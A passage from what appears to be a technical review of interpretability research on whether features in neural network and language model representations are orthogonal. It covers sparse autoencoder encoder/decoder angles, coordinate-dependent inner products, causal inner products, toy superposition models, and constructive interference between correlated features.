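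Other papers report the cosine or the angle. The table below converts these into the product of the lengths, assuming the inner product is 1. The last column gives $\sin\varphi_i$, the largest cosine the feature could have with another if readings were exact.

| Source | Own two vectors | Implied product of lengths | Largest cosine with another feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Deng, Gemma-2-9B, average over most layers | cosine about 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
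| Liu and Deng, Gemma-2-9B, early layers | cosine about 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, text embeddings | mean cosine 0.57 | 1.75 | 0.82 |
| *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* | 24° to 50° | 1.1 to 1.6 | 0.41 to 0.77 |

Liu and Deng also found substantially lower cosines in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. These conversions are rough because they treat averages as if they described individual features, and none of the four rows has its own measurement of the inner product. Exact readings are also an idealisation, since SAEs tolerate some interference because their activation functions set small readings to zero. Even so, the figures suggest that the lengths of SAE vectors allow considerable overlap between features.

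Two further results suggest that the angle between encoder and decoder vectors is useful. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are less similar when its decoder vector is closer to another feature's, as we would expect if encoders tilt away from overlapping features to reduce interference. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes the mismatch as a natural result of the two vectors' different roles.

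Brzozowski and Chung compared two ways of restricting the encoder. Forcing each encoder vector to equal its decoder vector made reconstructions worse than in a standard SAE, while requiring only that their inner product be 1 made them better. The second restriction doesn't limit the product of the lengths, because the encoder vector can have any component at right angles to the decoder vector. The encoder can still use that component to cancel interference.

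## Orthogonal under which inner product?

Limits on vector length restrict the angles between features, but lengths and angles both depend on the coordinates in which we write the activation vector. Readings don't. Take any invertible matrix $M$ and replace every representation vector $a_i$ by $Ma_i$, which turns each activation vector $h$ into $Mh$. Then replace every probe $b_i$ by $M^{-\top}b_i$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $M$. The inner products between probes and representation vectors stay the same:

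$$(M^{-\top}b_i)\cdot(Ma_j) = b_i^\top M^{-1}M a_j = b_i\cdot a_j.$$

The cat and happiness vectors, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, have a cosine of 0.6, and their exact probes are $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$. Now let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new representation vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are orthogonal, and the new probes are the same two vectors. The text with activation vector $(1.3, 0.4)$ now has the vector $(1, 0.5)$, and the probes still give 1 and 0.5. The representation vectors and probes all have length 1, although a length limit of 1.1 ruled this pair out in the original coordinates.

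A different matrix could make the angle between the two features less than one degree. Any linearly independent vectors are orthogonal in some coordinates, so if a layer stores at most $d$ features, all linearly independent, we can always describe them as orthogonal. With more than $d$ features, no coordinates make every pair orthogonal, but we can still change which pairs are orthogonal. For the three vectors at 120 degrees, shrinking the vertical axis by 42% puts two of them at right angles and leaves the third at 135 degrees to both.

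Of the three conditions called orthogonality, only zero interference does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Changing coordinates can even change the cosine between a feature's own two vectors. In the example, it rises from 0.8 to 1 for the cat feature.

We can also keep the coordinates and change the inner product. The Euclidean inner product of $Mx$ and $My$ equals $x^\top S y$ with $S = M^\top M$, so each choice of new coordinates corresponds to an inner product on the old ones. Setting $S = I$ gives the Euclidean inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that any claim about representations should specify which coordinate changes leave it true. For example, every invertible matrix preserves linear independence, but generally only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines.

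### The same predictions with different angles

A network's output stays the same if we multiply its hidden vector $h$ by an invertible matrix $M$ and replace the next layer's weight matrix $W$ with $WM^{-1}$, because $WM^{-1}Mh = Wh$. Cain measured how much this change of coordinates can alter cosines in two trained networks, a two-layer network that classifies handwritten digits (the Digits dataset) and a small convolutional network that classifies photographs (CIFAR-10). In each, Cain multiplied the hidden vectors by $M$ and the classifier's weights by $M^{-1}$.

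The predictions were the same for every test image, as the algebra implies they must be. But the cosine between two images' hidden vectors changed by an average of 0.13 on Digits and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The average overlap between the two lists, measured as shared entries divided by all distinct entries, was 0.72 in both networks.

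Cain says that about 28% of nearest neighbours changed on Digits. This somewhat overstates the change, because replacing a neighbour both removes a shared entry and adds a distinct one. An overlap of 0.72 means that between 16% and 28% of neighbours changed.

The effect grows with the condition number of the matrix, which is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a condition number of 1, the cosines don't change. At 20, the average change on CIFAR-10 was 0.08, and about 37% of images had a new nearest neighbour.

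These are small vision networks, and the cosines are between activation vectors rather than feature directions. The experiments show that predictions don't determine angles. They don't show that training would produce such different coordinates, because Cain supplied the matrices.

### Choosing an inner product to fit concepts

The last step of a language model has the same freedom. It scores token $y$ by $u_y \cdot h$, where $u_y$ is the token's output vector. If we replace every $u_y$ by $Au_y + c$ and every $h$ by $A^{-\top}h$, all the scores for a given context shift by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities don't change. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, conclude that the training objective can't determine an inner product, because it depends on these vectors only through the probabilities.

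"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes choosing an inner product that fits the meanings of concepts. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary separately, as gender and language can. A concept's direction is a difference of output vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". A causal inner product is one under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Orthogonality is therefore part of the definition, but experiments can test whether a particular inner product makes many such pairs orthogonal at once.

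Such an inner product would also give each concept a single direction. Let $b_W$ be the direction of concept $W$. Its representation vector $a_W$ is the change in $h$ that makes $W$ more likely without affecting any causally separable concept $Z$, so $b_W \cdot a_W > 0$ and $b_Z \cdot a_W = 0$. If $b_W^\top S b_Z$ is a causal inner product, the vector $Sb_W$ meets both conditions. When there are enough separable concepts to form a basis with $W$, only one direction meets both, so $a_W$ points along $Sb_W$. In coordinates that turn the causal inner product into the ordinary one, $a_W$ and $b_W$ then have the same direction.

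To find $S$, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If the vocabulary has $d$ mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis, this assumption implies that

$$\langle b_W, b_Z\rangle = b_W^\top \Sigma_u^{-1} b_Z$$

is a causal inner product, where $\Sigma_u$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Using it is equivalent to whitening the output vectors and then measuring ordinary angles.

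Other causal inner products exist. Making $d$ concepts mutually orthogonal imposes $d(d-1)/2$ conditions on a symmetric matrix with $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, which leaves $d$ numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them. The $d$ basis concepts are orthogonal under any choice, but the angles between other concepts can change.

### Testing the causal inner product

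"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests the covariance version of the inner product on LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors with 4,096 dimensions. The test covers 27 concepts, such as the change from "accept" to "accepts" or from "April" to "avril". Most come from a standard collection of word analogies, and each is represented by 4 to 63 word pairs. A concept's direction is the average difference between the output vectors in its pairs. For 26 of the concepts, a word pair aligned much better with the direction estimated from the other pairs than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

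Most pairs of concepts had a causal inner product near zero. The exceptions were mainly pairs of related concepts, such as verb forms or translations between languages. Capitalisation also overlapped with most of the language concepts. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because languages have different capitalisation rules.

The covariance comes from the whole vocabulary, not from the 27 concepts, so this test isn't circular. But it has no random baseline, and random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.016. The overlaps between related concepts are more informative, although shared words could produce some of them. The English-to-French and French-to-German directions both contain French output vectors, with opposite signs. If all output vectors were orthogonal and equally long, and both concepts used the same French words, the two directions would have a cosine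 of −0.5 whatever the words meant. English-to-French and German-to-Spanish share no language, and their directions are nearly orthogonal, as this explanation predicts.

Park and colleagues also added the vector $\Sigma_u^{-1}b_W$ to the final activation vector for contexts such as "Long live the". The gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but didn't change the odds of "King" over "king". This test is less independent of the first than it looks. Adding a vector in the last layer changes the log-odds by that vector's inner product with a difference of output vectors, whatever the context is, so the experiment measures causal inner products again.

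In LLaMA-2, most causally separable concepts were unexpectedly also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary Euclidean inner product, although the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many others. Jiang and colleagues try to explain such Euclidean orthogonality as a result of training. In Gemma-2B, however, only the causal inner product, of the two, gave angles that matched the concepts' meanings.

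### Animals, mammals and birds

"Is an animal" has no natural opposite, so pairs like "king" and "queen" can't define it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They whiten the output vectors and look for a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ that makes animal words more likely when added to the activation vector. Adding it must not change the relative probabilities of "dog" and "cat", so all animal words must have the same inner product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. All other words must also share one inner product with it, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero. They then set the vector's length so that the inner product for animal words is $\|\ell_{\text{animal}}\|^2$.

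If such vectors exist, the theorem says that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}} \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}}.$$

The first difference distinguishes mammals from other animals, and the second distinguishes birds from mammals. Making a text more likely to mention an animal shouldn't affect either distinction, so the animal direction is orthogonal to both differences under the causal inner product. The same reasoning applies further down the hierarchy, where the step from "animal" to "mammal" is orthogonal to the step from "mammal" to "dog".

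The vectors for "animal" and "mammal" are not orthogonal. For example, $(2, 0, 0)$ for animals, $(2, 1, 0)$ for mammals and $(2, 0, 1)$ for birds satisfy the theorem, but the cosine is 0.89 between animals and mammals and 0.8 between mammals and birds. Costa and colleagues describe a "conditional orthogonality" in which a category is orthogonal to its subcategory. This fits the theorem only if the subcategory's vector contains just what distinguishes the subcategory from its parent.

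Park and colleagues tested the theorem on Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that organises English words into a hierarchy of meanings. To estimate each category's vector, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis to look for a direction that separates the category's words from the rest and keeps their projections close together.

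When the estimate used 70% of a category's words, the projections of the remaining words were close to the predicted value, and those of random words were near zero. The cosines between parent vectors and child-minus-parent differences were also near zero, and LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

They also added a parent direction, the plant-to-animal vector. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.1. It changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so many individual word pairs shifted.

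### Does whitening make everything orthogonal?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenge both papers in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025). They applied the hierarchy paper's code to concepts that shouldn't show the same geometry, including a set of emotion words grouped under headings such as joy and sadness. They expected joy words to have negative values along the sadness direction, since joy and sadness are opposites, but the values centred on zero.

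Five categories of roughly a hundred random words each (one category included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly") showed the same orthogonality as the animal categories. So did concepts whose output vectors came from a random, untrained matrix.

The hierarchy paper had also reported that the vectors for categories such as mammal, bird and fish form a simplex, the general name for shapes like triangles and tetrahedra. The random categories formed simplices too, as expected, because a few vectors in thousands of dimensions almost always do, just as three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line. The hierarchy paper also makes a more demanding prediction, that the words in each category cluster around that category's corner of the simplex.

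Golechha and colleagues explain the orthogonality in two cases. If the number of dimensions is at least the number of tokens, whitening can make all the output vectors orthogonal and equally long. Suppose the vocabulary consists of the letters a to f, and their whitened vectors are the six coordinate axes. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". The vector for bleggs is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)$ and the vector for lants is $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. Their difference is $(2/3, -1/3, -1/3, 0, 0, 0)$, whose inner product with the blegg vector is

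$$\tfrac{2}{9} - \tfrac{1}{9} - \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.$$

The theorem therefore holds for a meaningless hierarchy, and it would hold for any other grouping of the letters. (Subtracting the mean before whitening gives the six vectors pairwise cosines of −0.2 instead of 0, but the blegg and lant vectors still satisfy the theorem.)

Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all their output vectors orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that most will be nearly orthogonal anyway, because random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.022. Even an invented hierarchy should then approximately satisfy the theorem, so small cosines in a real hierarchy are weak evidence that the model has learned it.

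Trained output vectors aren't random, but whitening supports much of this argument. Whitened vectors have equal variance in every direction. If they also have equal lengths, their average squared cosine is the minimum the rank argument allows for that many vectors. A typical pair is then nearly orthogonal whatever the model has learned. But particular groups of words can still overlap strongly. For example, if two tokens have identical output vectors, those vectors remain identical after whitening.

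### The reply and the random baselines

After an early version of the critique appeared, one of the hierarchy paper's authors agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the published version adds several.

One baseline replaces each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. If $c$ is the category's vector and $p$ is the replacement parent's, the cosine between $c - p$ and $p$ is far from zero. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that high dimensionality alone doesn't explain their result. But random vectors would give a nonzero cosine here too. When $c$ and $p$ are orthogonal and equally long, $c - p$ has a cosine of −0.71 with $p$ because it contains $-p$.

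Shuffling the output vectors among the tokens is a better control. It removes the connection between vectors and meanings but leaves the word lists unchanged, so "dog" is still in both the mammal list and the animal list. The orthogonality remained after shuffling, for the same reason as in the example with six letters. So near-zero cosines estimated from full word lists are not evidence of semantic structure.

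Park and colleagues then estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that a parent's sample didn't include every word in its subcategory's sample. The cosines fell to around −0.2 with shuffled output vectors but stayed near zero with the original ones. Random vectors should behave like the shuffled ones. If each estimate is a plain average, the expected cosine is about −0.24 when a subcategory contains half of its parent's words and −0.16 when it contains a quarter. The choice of sample matters much less for a real category because its words share a component that appears in any large sample.

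This answers part of the critique by showing that some of the geometry reflects meaning, but it is weaker evidence for the causal inner product itself. Park and colleagues show that the orthogonality disappears in Gemma-2B under the Euclidean inner product, but that comparison uses full word lists. Shuffled vectors also pass the full-list test after whitening, so the comparison can't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of whitening. Yao and colleagues also see the dispute as being about which inner product justifies calling the concepts orthogonal.

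The objection about joy and sadness is less convincing. Golechha and colleagues argue that treating opposites as orthogonal makes it impossible to steer a model both ways. But the hierarchy paper represents the contrast between two categories by the difference of their vectors, so one can steer either way by adding or subtracting $\ell_{\text{joy}} - \ell_{\text{sadness}}$. Park and colleagues, who wrote the hierarchy paper, also replied that some contexts should make both joy words and sadness words more likely, so the theory doesn't predict a negative cosine.

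Both papers by Park and colleagues deal only with the final layer, because the whitening relies on output vectors. They leave open how to interpret the geometry of earlier layers. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on their inner product.

### What could make Euclidean angles meaningful?

A transformer's design allows many changes of coordinates in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, though it doesn't allow every change everywhere. Each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the inner products between queries and keys determine how much one token draws on another. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and all the keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ leaves these inner products unchanged, and the model's weights can absorb both matrices.

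Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between keys aren't properties of the function a model computes. Rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, limit the key changes that preserve this function to separate rotations and rescalings of pairs of coordinates. Rescaling some pairs more than others still changes the cosines between keys. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding keys according to these cosines, so it could discard different keys in two models with identical outputs.

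These changes to queries and keys don't affect the residual stream, the running activation vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Normalisation limits how we can change coordinates in the residual stream. A common type, RMSNorm, divides the activation vector by its length, up to a constant. A matrix $M$ generally changes the lengths of different activation vectors by different factors, and later weights can't correct for a factor that depends on the input. The exceptions are rotations and reflections, with or without uniform scaling, and these preserve angles. So any change of coordinates throughout the residual stream that keeps the outputs exactly the same also preserves the Euclidean angles between features.

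This restriction is weaker in practice than it sounds, because normalisation depends on the length of the whole vector, not on the angles between features. If most of that length comes from a few shared directions, a matrix could keep those directions fixed and greatly change the angles between other features with little effect on the outputs. Some other changes don't affect the predictions at all. The final normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, so doubling one scale and halving the matching coordinate of every output vector changes the angles between output vectors but not the predictions, provided the model doesn't also use those vectors for its input.

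The optimiser's updates can depend on the choice of coordinates even when the network's predictions don't. If we stretch a layer's coordinates and adjust the weights to compensate, the network computes the same function, but the next step of gradient descent generally changes that function differently than it would have without the stretch. Rotating the coordinates doesn't affect plain gradient descent, but it can affect Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately.

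Park and colleagues suggest that initialisation or a regularising effect of training might explain why Euclidean angles worked fairly well in LLaMA-2. If either left the output vectors with roughly equal variance in all directions, whitening would change little, and the Euclidean and causal inner products would nearly agree.

Weight decay also treats coordinates unequally, because stretching changes the sum of squared weights and rotation doesn't. Yao and colleagues make the same point about penalising the length of a trained probe. In a simple case, weight decay even selects coordinates in which features are orthogonal. Suppose a layer stores $d$ features in $d$ dimensions with exact probes, and weight decay penalises only the representation vectors and probes. The smallest possible penalty is again 2 per feature, reached only when $a_i = b_i$ and both have length 1. If this holds for every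 feature, the features are orthogonal because of biorthogonality. Some matrix $M$ always achieves this, as in the example with cats and happiness, but no matrix can if there are more than $d$ features.

None of these influences proves that Euclidean angles reflect how a model uses its features. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles are facts about the particular set of weights a developer ends up with. But they argue that when an equivalent set of weights would have different angles, researchers need to show that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs before generalizing.

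## Does training push features toward orthogonality?

Training sometimes makes features orthogonal, but it can also make them point in opposite or nearly parallel directions. The result depends mainly on which features occur together, how many spare dimensions the layer has, and how strongly training penalises long vectors. Most of the evidence comes from small networks whose features the researchers choose themselves, so they know which vector belongs to which feature.

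### Independent features in toy networks

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress a list of $m$ feature values into $d$ dimensions and reconstruct it, each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The networks compute

$$h = \sum_i z_i a_i, \qquad \hat z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i \cdot h + \beta_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is a learned constant called a bias. Training minimises the average of $\sum_i I_i (z_i - \hat z_i)^2$, where the weight $I_i$ sets the importance of feature $i$. The same vector stores and reads each feature, so overlap between two vectors is interference.

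Without the ReLU, storing more than $d$ independent features has no benefit, so the network stores the $d$ most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. The ReLU network does the same when features are usually active. As features become sparser, it stores extra ones, at first in antipodal pairs, in which one representation vector is the negative of the other.

Two equally important features in one dimension show why. Suppose each is independently active with probability $p$. If the network stores only one and always outputs the average value of the other, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$. If it stores both in opposite directions, the ReLU recovers both values unless both features are active. When both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, so the average loss is $p^2/3$. Opposite directions are better whenever $p$ is below $4/7$. For $p = 0.1$, the loss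 is 0.031 with one feature stored and 0.003 with both. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch between the two arrangements in trained networks. The networks can also learn a negative bias, which lets the ReLU remove small positive interference.

In larger networks with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups arranged as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms. Cosines within a group are large, such as −1 in a pair and −0.5 in a triangle, but different groups tend to occupy orthogonal subspaces. If opposite pairs fill all 30 dimensions, each of the 60 stored features is opposite one other feature and orthogonal to the remaining 58. The average squared interference is then 1/59, the minimum that the rank argument allows. For random directions, it is 1/30.

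*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains these shapes using the matrix $\sum_i a_i a_i^\top$. It proves that when the features in such a network use all the available capacity, each lies in a single eigenspace of this matrix, a subspace in which the matrix scales every vector by the same factor. Different eigenspaces are orthogonal, so features in different eigenspaces don't interfere. In the paper's example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to that plane.

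Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

### Features that occur together

How much an overlap increases the loss depends on how often both features are active. The table gives the loss for two features that share one dimension, each active on 10% of inputs. In the "same direction" column, the network outputs half the sum of the two values for each feature.

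| | Opposite directions | Same direction | Only one stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 0 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Independent | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Always active together | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.031 |

A second dimension would allow orthogonal vectors and reduce the loss to zero in every row. It would barely lower the loss for features that never occur together, because they can share a dimension without error. When dimensions are scarce, it therefore makes sense to reserve orthogonal directions for features that occur together.

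Elhage and colleagues trained networks on correlated features, which switched on and off together but had independent values when active. Training placed these features at right angles if there was room, placed them close together if there was less room, and merged them into a single direction for their sum if there was less still. When at most one feature in a set could be active, training tended to place the features in opposite directions.

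For example, "fur", "ears" and "eyes" might occur together in pictures of animals, and "corners", "windows" and "doors" in pictures of buildings. When a model had three dimensions to represent two such sets of three features, training often made the features within each set orthogonal and placed each one opposite a feature from the other set. "Fur" would then be orthogonal to "ears" and opposite "windows".

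This reverses the usual claim that unrelated features are orthogonal. In these networks, related features get the right angles, while features with little in common overlap. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which a model could store in the same dimensions because they almost never appear in the same text. (Such features are unrelated in meaning but not statistically independent, since the presence of one makes the other less likely.)

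### Predicting the next token

The toy networks reconstruct their input, whereas a language model predicts the next token. Jiang and colleagues study a simplified version of prediction in which every combination of yes-or-no concepts has its own token. "King" might represent royal and male, and "queen" royal and female. A context determines some concepts but not others. For example, after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the next token must be royal but could be male or female. A token's probability is the probability of its combination of concepts, given the concepts that the context determines.

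Their zero-interference theorem comes from comparing two contexts. Let $h$ be the activation vector for a context that settles nothing and $h'$ the vector for one that settles only that the next word is royal. "King" and "queen" are both royal, so the extra information doesn't change the odds of one against the other. If the model predicts these probabilities exactly, then

$$(u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{queen}}) \cdot (h' - h) = 0,$$

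where $u$ is a token's output vector. Royalty therefore doesn't interfere with the reading of gender.

The theorem assumes that every combination of concepts has a positive probability and that the two concepts are separated in a graph of statistical dependencies. The comparison above doesn't need the second assumption. The odds of "king" against "queen" stay the same when the context makes clear that the person is royal, even if most royals in the training text are men. The argument therefore applies to concepts that can vary separately, whether or not they are statistically independent.

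The output-vector differences are themselves orthogonal if each concept's representation vector and probe point the same way, and Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent encourages this. A context that settles the next word as female must give "king" a probability of zero, which the model can approach only by making an inner product ever larger. In the simplest case, the loss is $L = e^{-a \cdot b}$, and one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

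$$a \leftarrow a + \eta L\, b, \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta L\, a.$$

Each step multiplies $a + b$ by $1 + \eta L$ and $a - b$ by $1 - \eta L$. The sum grows without limit while the difference shrinks, so $a$ and $b$ turn toward the same direction. The theorem for the prediction task itself covers only one concept at a time and assumes that the starting vectors are mutually orthogonal.

Jiang and colleagues trained small models on three to seven concepts whose dependencies formed a random graph. The average cosine between a concept's direction in the output vectors and its direction in the activations was between 0.97 and 0.99. Different concepts were nearly orthogonal even when the graph didn't separate them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the vectors become long because the inner product between a concept's own two vectors must be large, while inner products between different concepts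 often must stay small.

The setup of these simulations favoured orthogonality. They had as many dimensions as concepts, so every concept could have its own axis. The conditional probabilities were all between 0.3 and 0.7, which keeps the correlation between any two concepts at or below 0.4. The results are therefore weak evidence about strongly related concepts or superposition.

A concept's two directions also matched less closely in a more realistic simulation. With twelve concepts and some combinations that never occurred, the average cosine between the two directions fell to 0.70. A real vocabulary lacks tokens for most combinations. Jiang and colleagues warn that their conditions can fail in language models, because different combinations of concepts may share a token and the two directions may not match perfectly. In LLaMA-2, a concept's two directions were less similar than in the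 simulations.

### When interference helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference can supply part of the correct reading when features are correlated, whereas in the toy networks and the theorem it is an error to avoid.

The simplest case is an autoencoder without a ReLU. After subtracting each feature's mean, let $z$ be the list of $m$ feature values, and let $P$ be the $m \times m$ matrix of inner products $a_i \cdot a_j$. The reconstruction is $Pz$. The best $P$ is the projection onto the top $d$ principal components of the feature lists. If the lists vary along only $d$ directions, this projection leaves every list unchanged, so $Pz = z$. For feature $i$, this means

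$$z_i = \|a_i\|^2 z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (a_i \cdot a_j)\, z_j.$$

The sum on the right is the total interference, which must therefore equal $(1 - \|a_i\|^2)\, z_i$. It is proportional to the true value and has the same sign, so Prieto and colleagues call it constructive.

Suppose, for example, that mentions of the twelve months depend only on the time of year a text is about. Let $z_k = \cos(\theta - \theta_k)$, where $\theta$ is that time of year expressed as an angle and the $\theta_k$ are twelve positions 30 degrees apart. Each $z_k$ is a linear combination of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, so two dimensions are enough. The projection gives each month a representation vector of squared length 1/6. The twelve vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, so the cosine between neighbouring months is 0.87. A month's own vector supplies one sixth of its reading, and the other eleven months supply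 the rest.

These readings are exact even though each probe equals its representation vector and most of the vectors overlap. This is possible because the months can't vary separately, so they violate an assumption of the original argument for orthogonality. A month that appeared alone would read as 1/6, but that can't happen in this example.

The projection also needs much shorter vectors. Their squared lengths sum to the trace of $P$, which is $d$ (2 in this example). Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires vectors of about length 1, so their squared lengths sum to about $m$ (12 in this example). Weight decay penalises this sum, so it favours the projection.

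Real text varies along more than a few directions, so the projection leaves errors. A ReLU with a negative bias can then remove false positives, and one network can use both mechanisms.

The circle follows from how often the months occur together. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that how often two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them. The principal components of such data are sine and cosine waves around the year. When nearby months co-occur most, the slowest sine and cosine dominate, and together they form a circle. The circle persisted when the researchers removed every sentence containing two months. They prove that it is robust in this way when a hidden variable, such as the time of year, governs co-occurrence.

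*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries. In music, for example, learned chord vectors form a circle of fifths because of symmetry under transposition and inversion.

### Testing constructive interference on text

Prieto and colleagues trained linear and ReLU autoencoders on twelve artificial features correlated like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, both autoencoders arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged them in antipodal pairs instead. Twelve features need at least six dimensions to form separate antipodal pairs. With twelve dimensions, all the features were orthogonal.

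The next experiment used passages from Wikipedia. Each of 10,000 common words was a feature, with the value 1 if the word appeared in the passage and 0 if it didn't. This makes the correlations between features realistic, while the features themselves are still known.

A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in the months ($R^2 = 0.98$) from a ReLU network's activations, although no two months were orthogonal. This confirms that a linear decoder can read overlapping features. It is weaker evidence that the overlap helped, because the researchers trained the decoder separately, so it could have learned to cancel the interference.

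Comparing words in context with words alone gives more direct evidence. The network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. On real passages, however, the $R^2$ for "Beatles" was above 0.5, and other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of validation samples containing it. "Christmas" alone gave a reading of only 0.2, and words such as "December" helped bring it closer to 1. When these words appeared without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive.

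Related words also formed clusters in networks with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. The researchers identified the clusters on two-dimensional maps made with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve the original angles. The inner products between months are a more direct measurement. As dimensions increased, the months became nearly orthogonal, while the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped.

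A network can place a word near related words without representing it accurately. Even words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 formed meaningful clusters. For example, a network can place a rare medical term near other medical terms by storing what they share, without storing enough to tell whether that term is present.

### Correlation, spare dimensions and weight decay

A small calculation shows how toy networks can make correlated features either orthogonal or nearly parallel. It uses a linear autoencoder with two dimensions and two words, each with variance $v$ and with correlation $\rho$ between them. The training loss includes a penalty of $c$ times the sum of the squared vector lengths.

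The two principal components are the sum and the difference of the words, with variances $v(1+\rho)$ and $v(1-\rho)$. If the network keeps a component of variance $\lambda$ at strength $s$, the component adds $\lambda(1-s)^2$ to the error and $cs$ to the penalty. The total is smallest at

$$s = 1 - \frac{c}{2\lambda},$$

or at zero if this is negative. With strengths $s_+$ for the sum and $s_-$ for the difference, the cosine between the two representation vectors is $(s_+ - s_-)/(s_+ + s_-)$.

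Without weight decay, both strengths are 1 and the vectors are orthogonal, however correlated the words are. With weight decay, the vectors of uncorrelated words stay orthogonal, but those of correlated words move closer together. For $\rho = 0.8$ and $c = 0.2v$, the strengths are 0.94 and 0.5, so the cosine is 0.31. At $c = 0.4v$, the network drops the difference and the two vectors become parallel. They also become parallel if the network has only one dimension, because it then keeps only the sum.

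Training therefore favours orthogonality when there are spare dimensions, and overlap between correlated features when there is weight decay or too few dimensions. This simple model also supports the usual claim about unrelated features, if "unrelated" means uncorrelated. But it has no ReLU, so it leaves out the advantage of putting sparse, independent features in opposite directions.

The two sets of experiments also used different kinds of correlation. In Elhage and colleagues' correlated pairs, the features switched on together but had independent values. When the features are sparse, the difference between them carries about an eighth of the pair's variance, all of which is lost if they are merged. Prieto and colleagues point out that every principal component mattered in that setup. In text, many words share a smaller number of strong patterns, so a network loses less by dropping the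 weaker components.

Weight decay can have the opposite effect on independent features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks with 10 to 100 dimensions on 1,000 features, some much more common than others. With strong weight decay, the networks stored only the most common features, and their vectors overlapped little. With weak weight decay, or negative weight decay (which pushes vectors toward length 1), the networks stored nearly all the features with overlapping vectors. Independent features have no shared component that the network could keep, so the penalty removes the rare ones, whose variance is small.

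It is less clear which effect dominates in a language model. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer trained with weight decay, but its task was to list the words that had already appeared, not to predict the next one. They can't yet fully explain when each effect dominates, and their autoencoders use the same vectors for storing and reading. A model with separate vectors could also store correlated features close together and use the reading vectors to cancel the overlap.

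### Pressures other than co-occurrence

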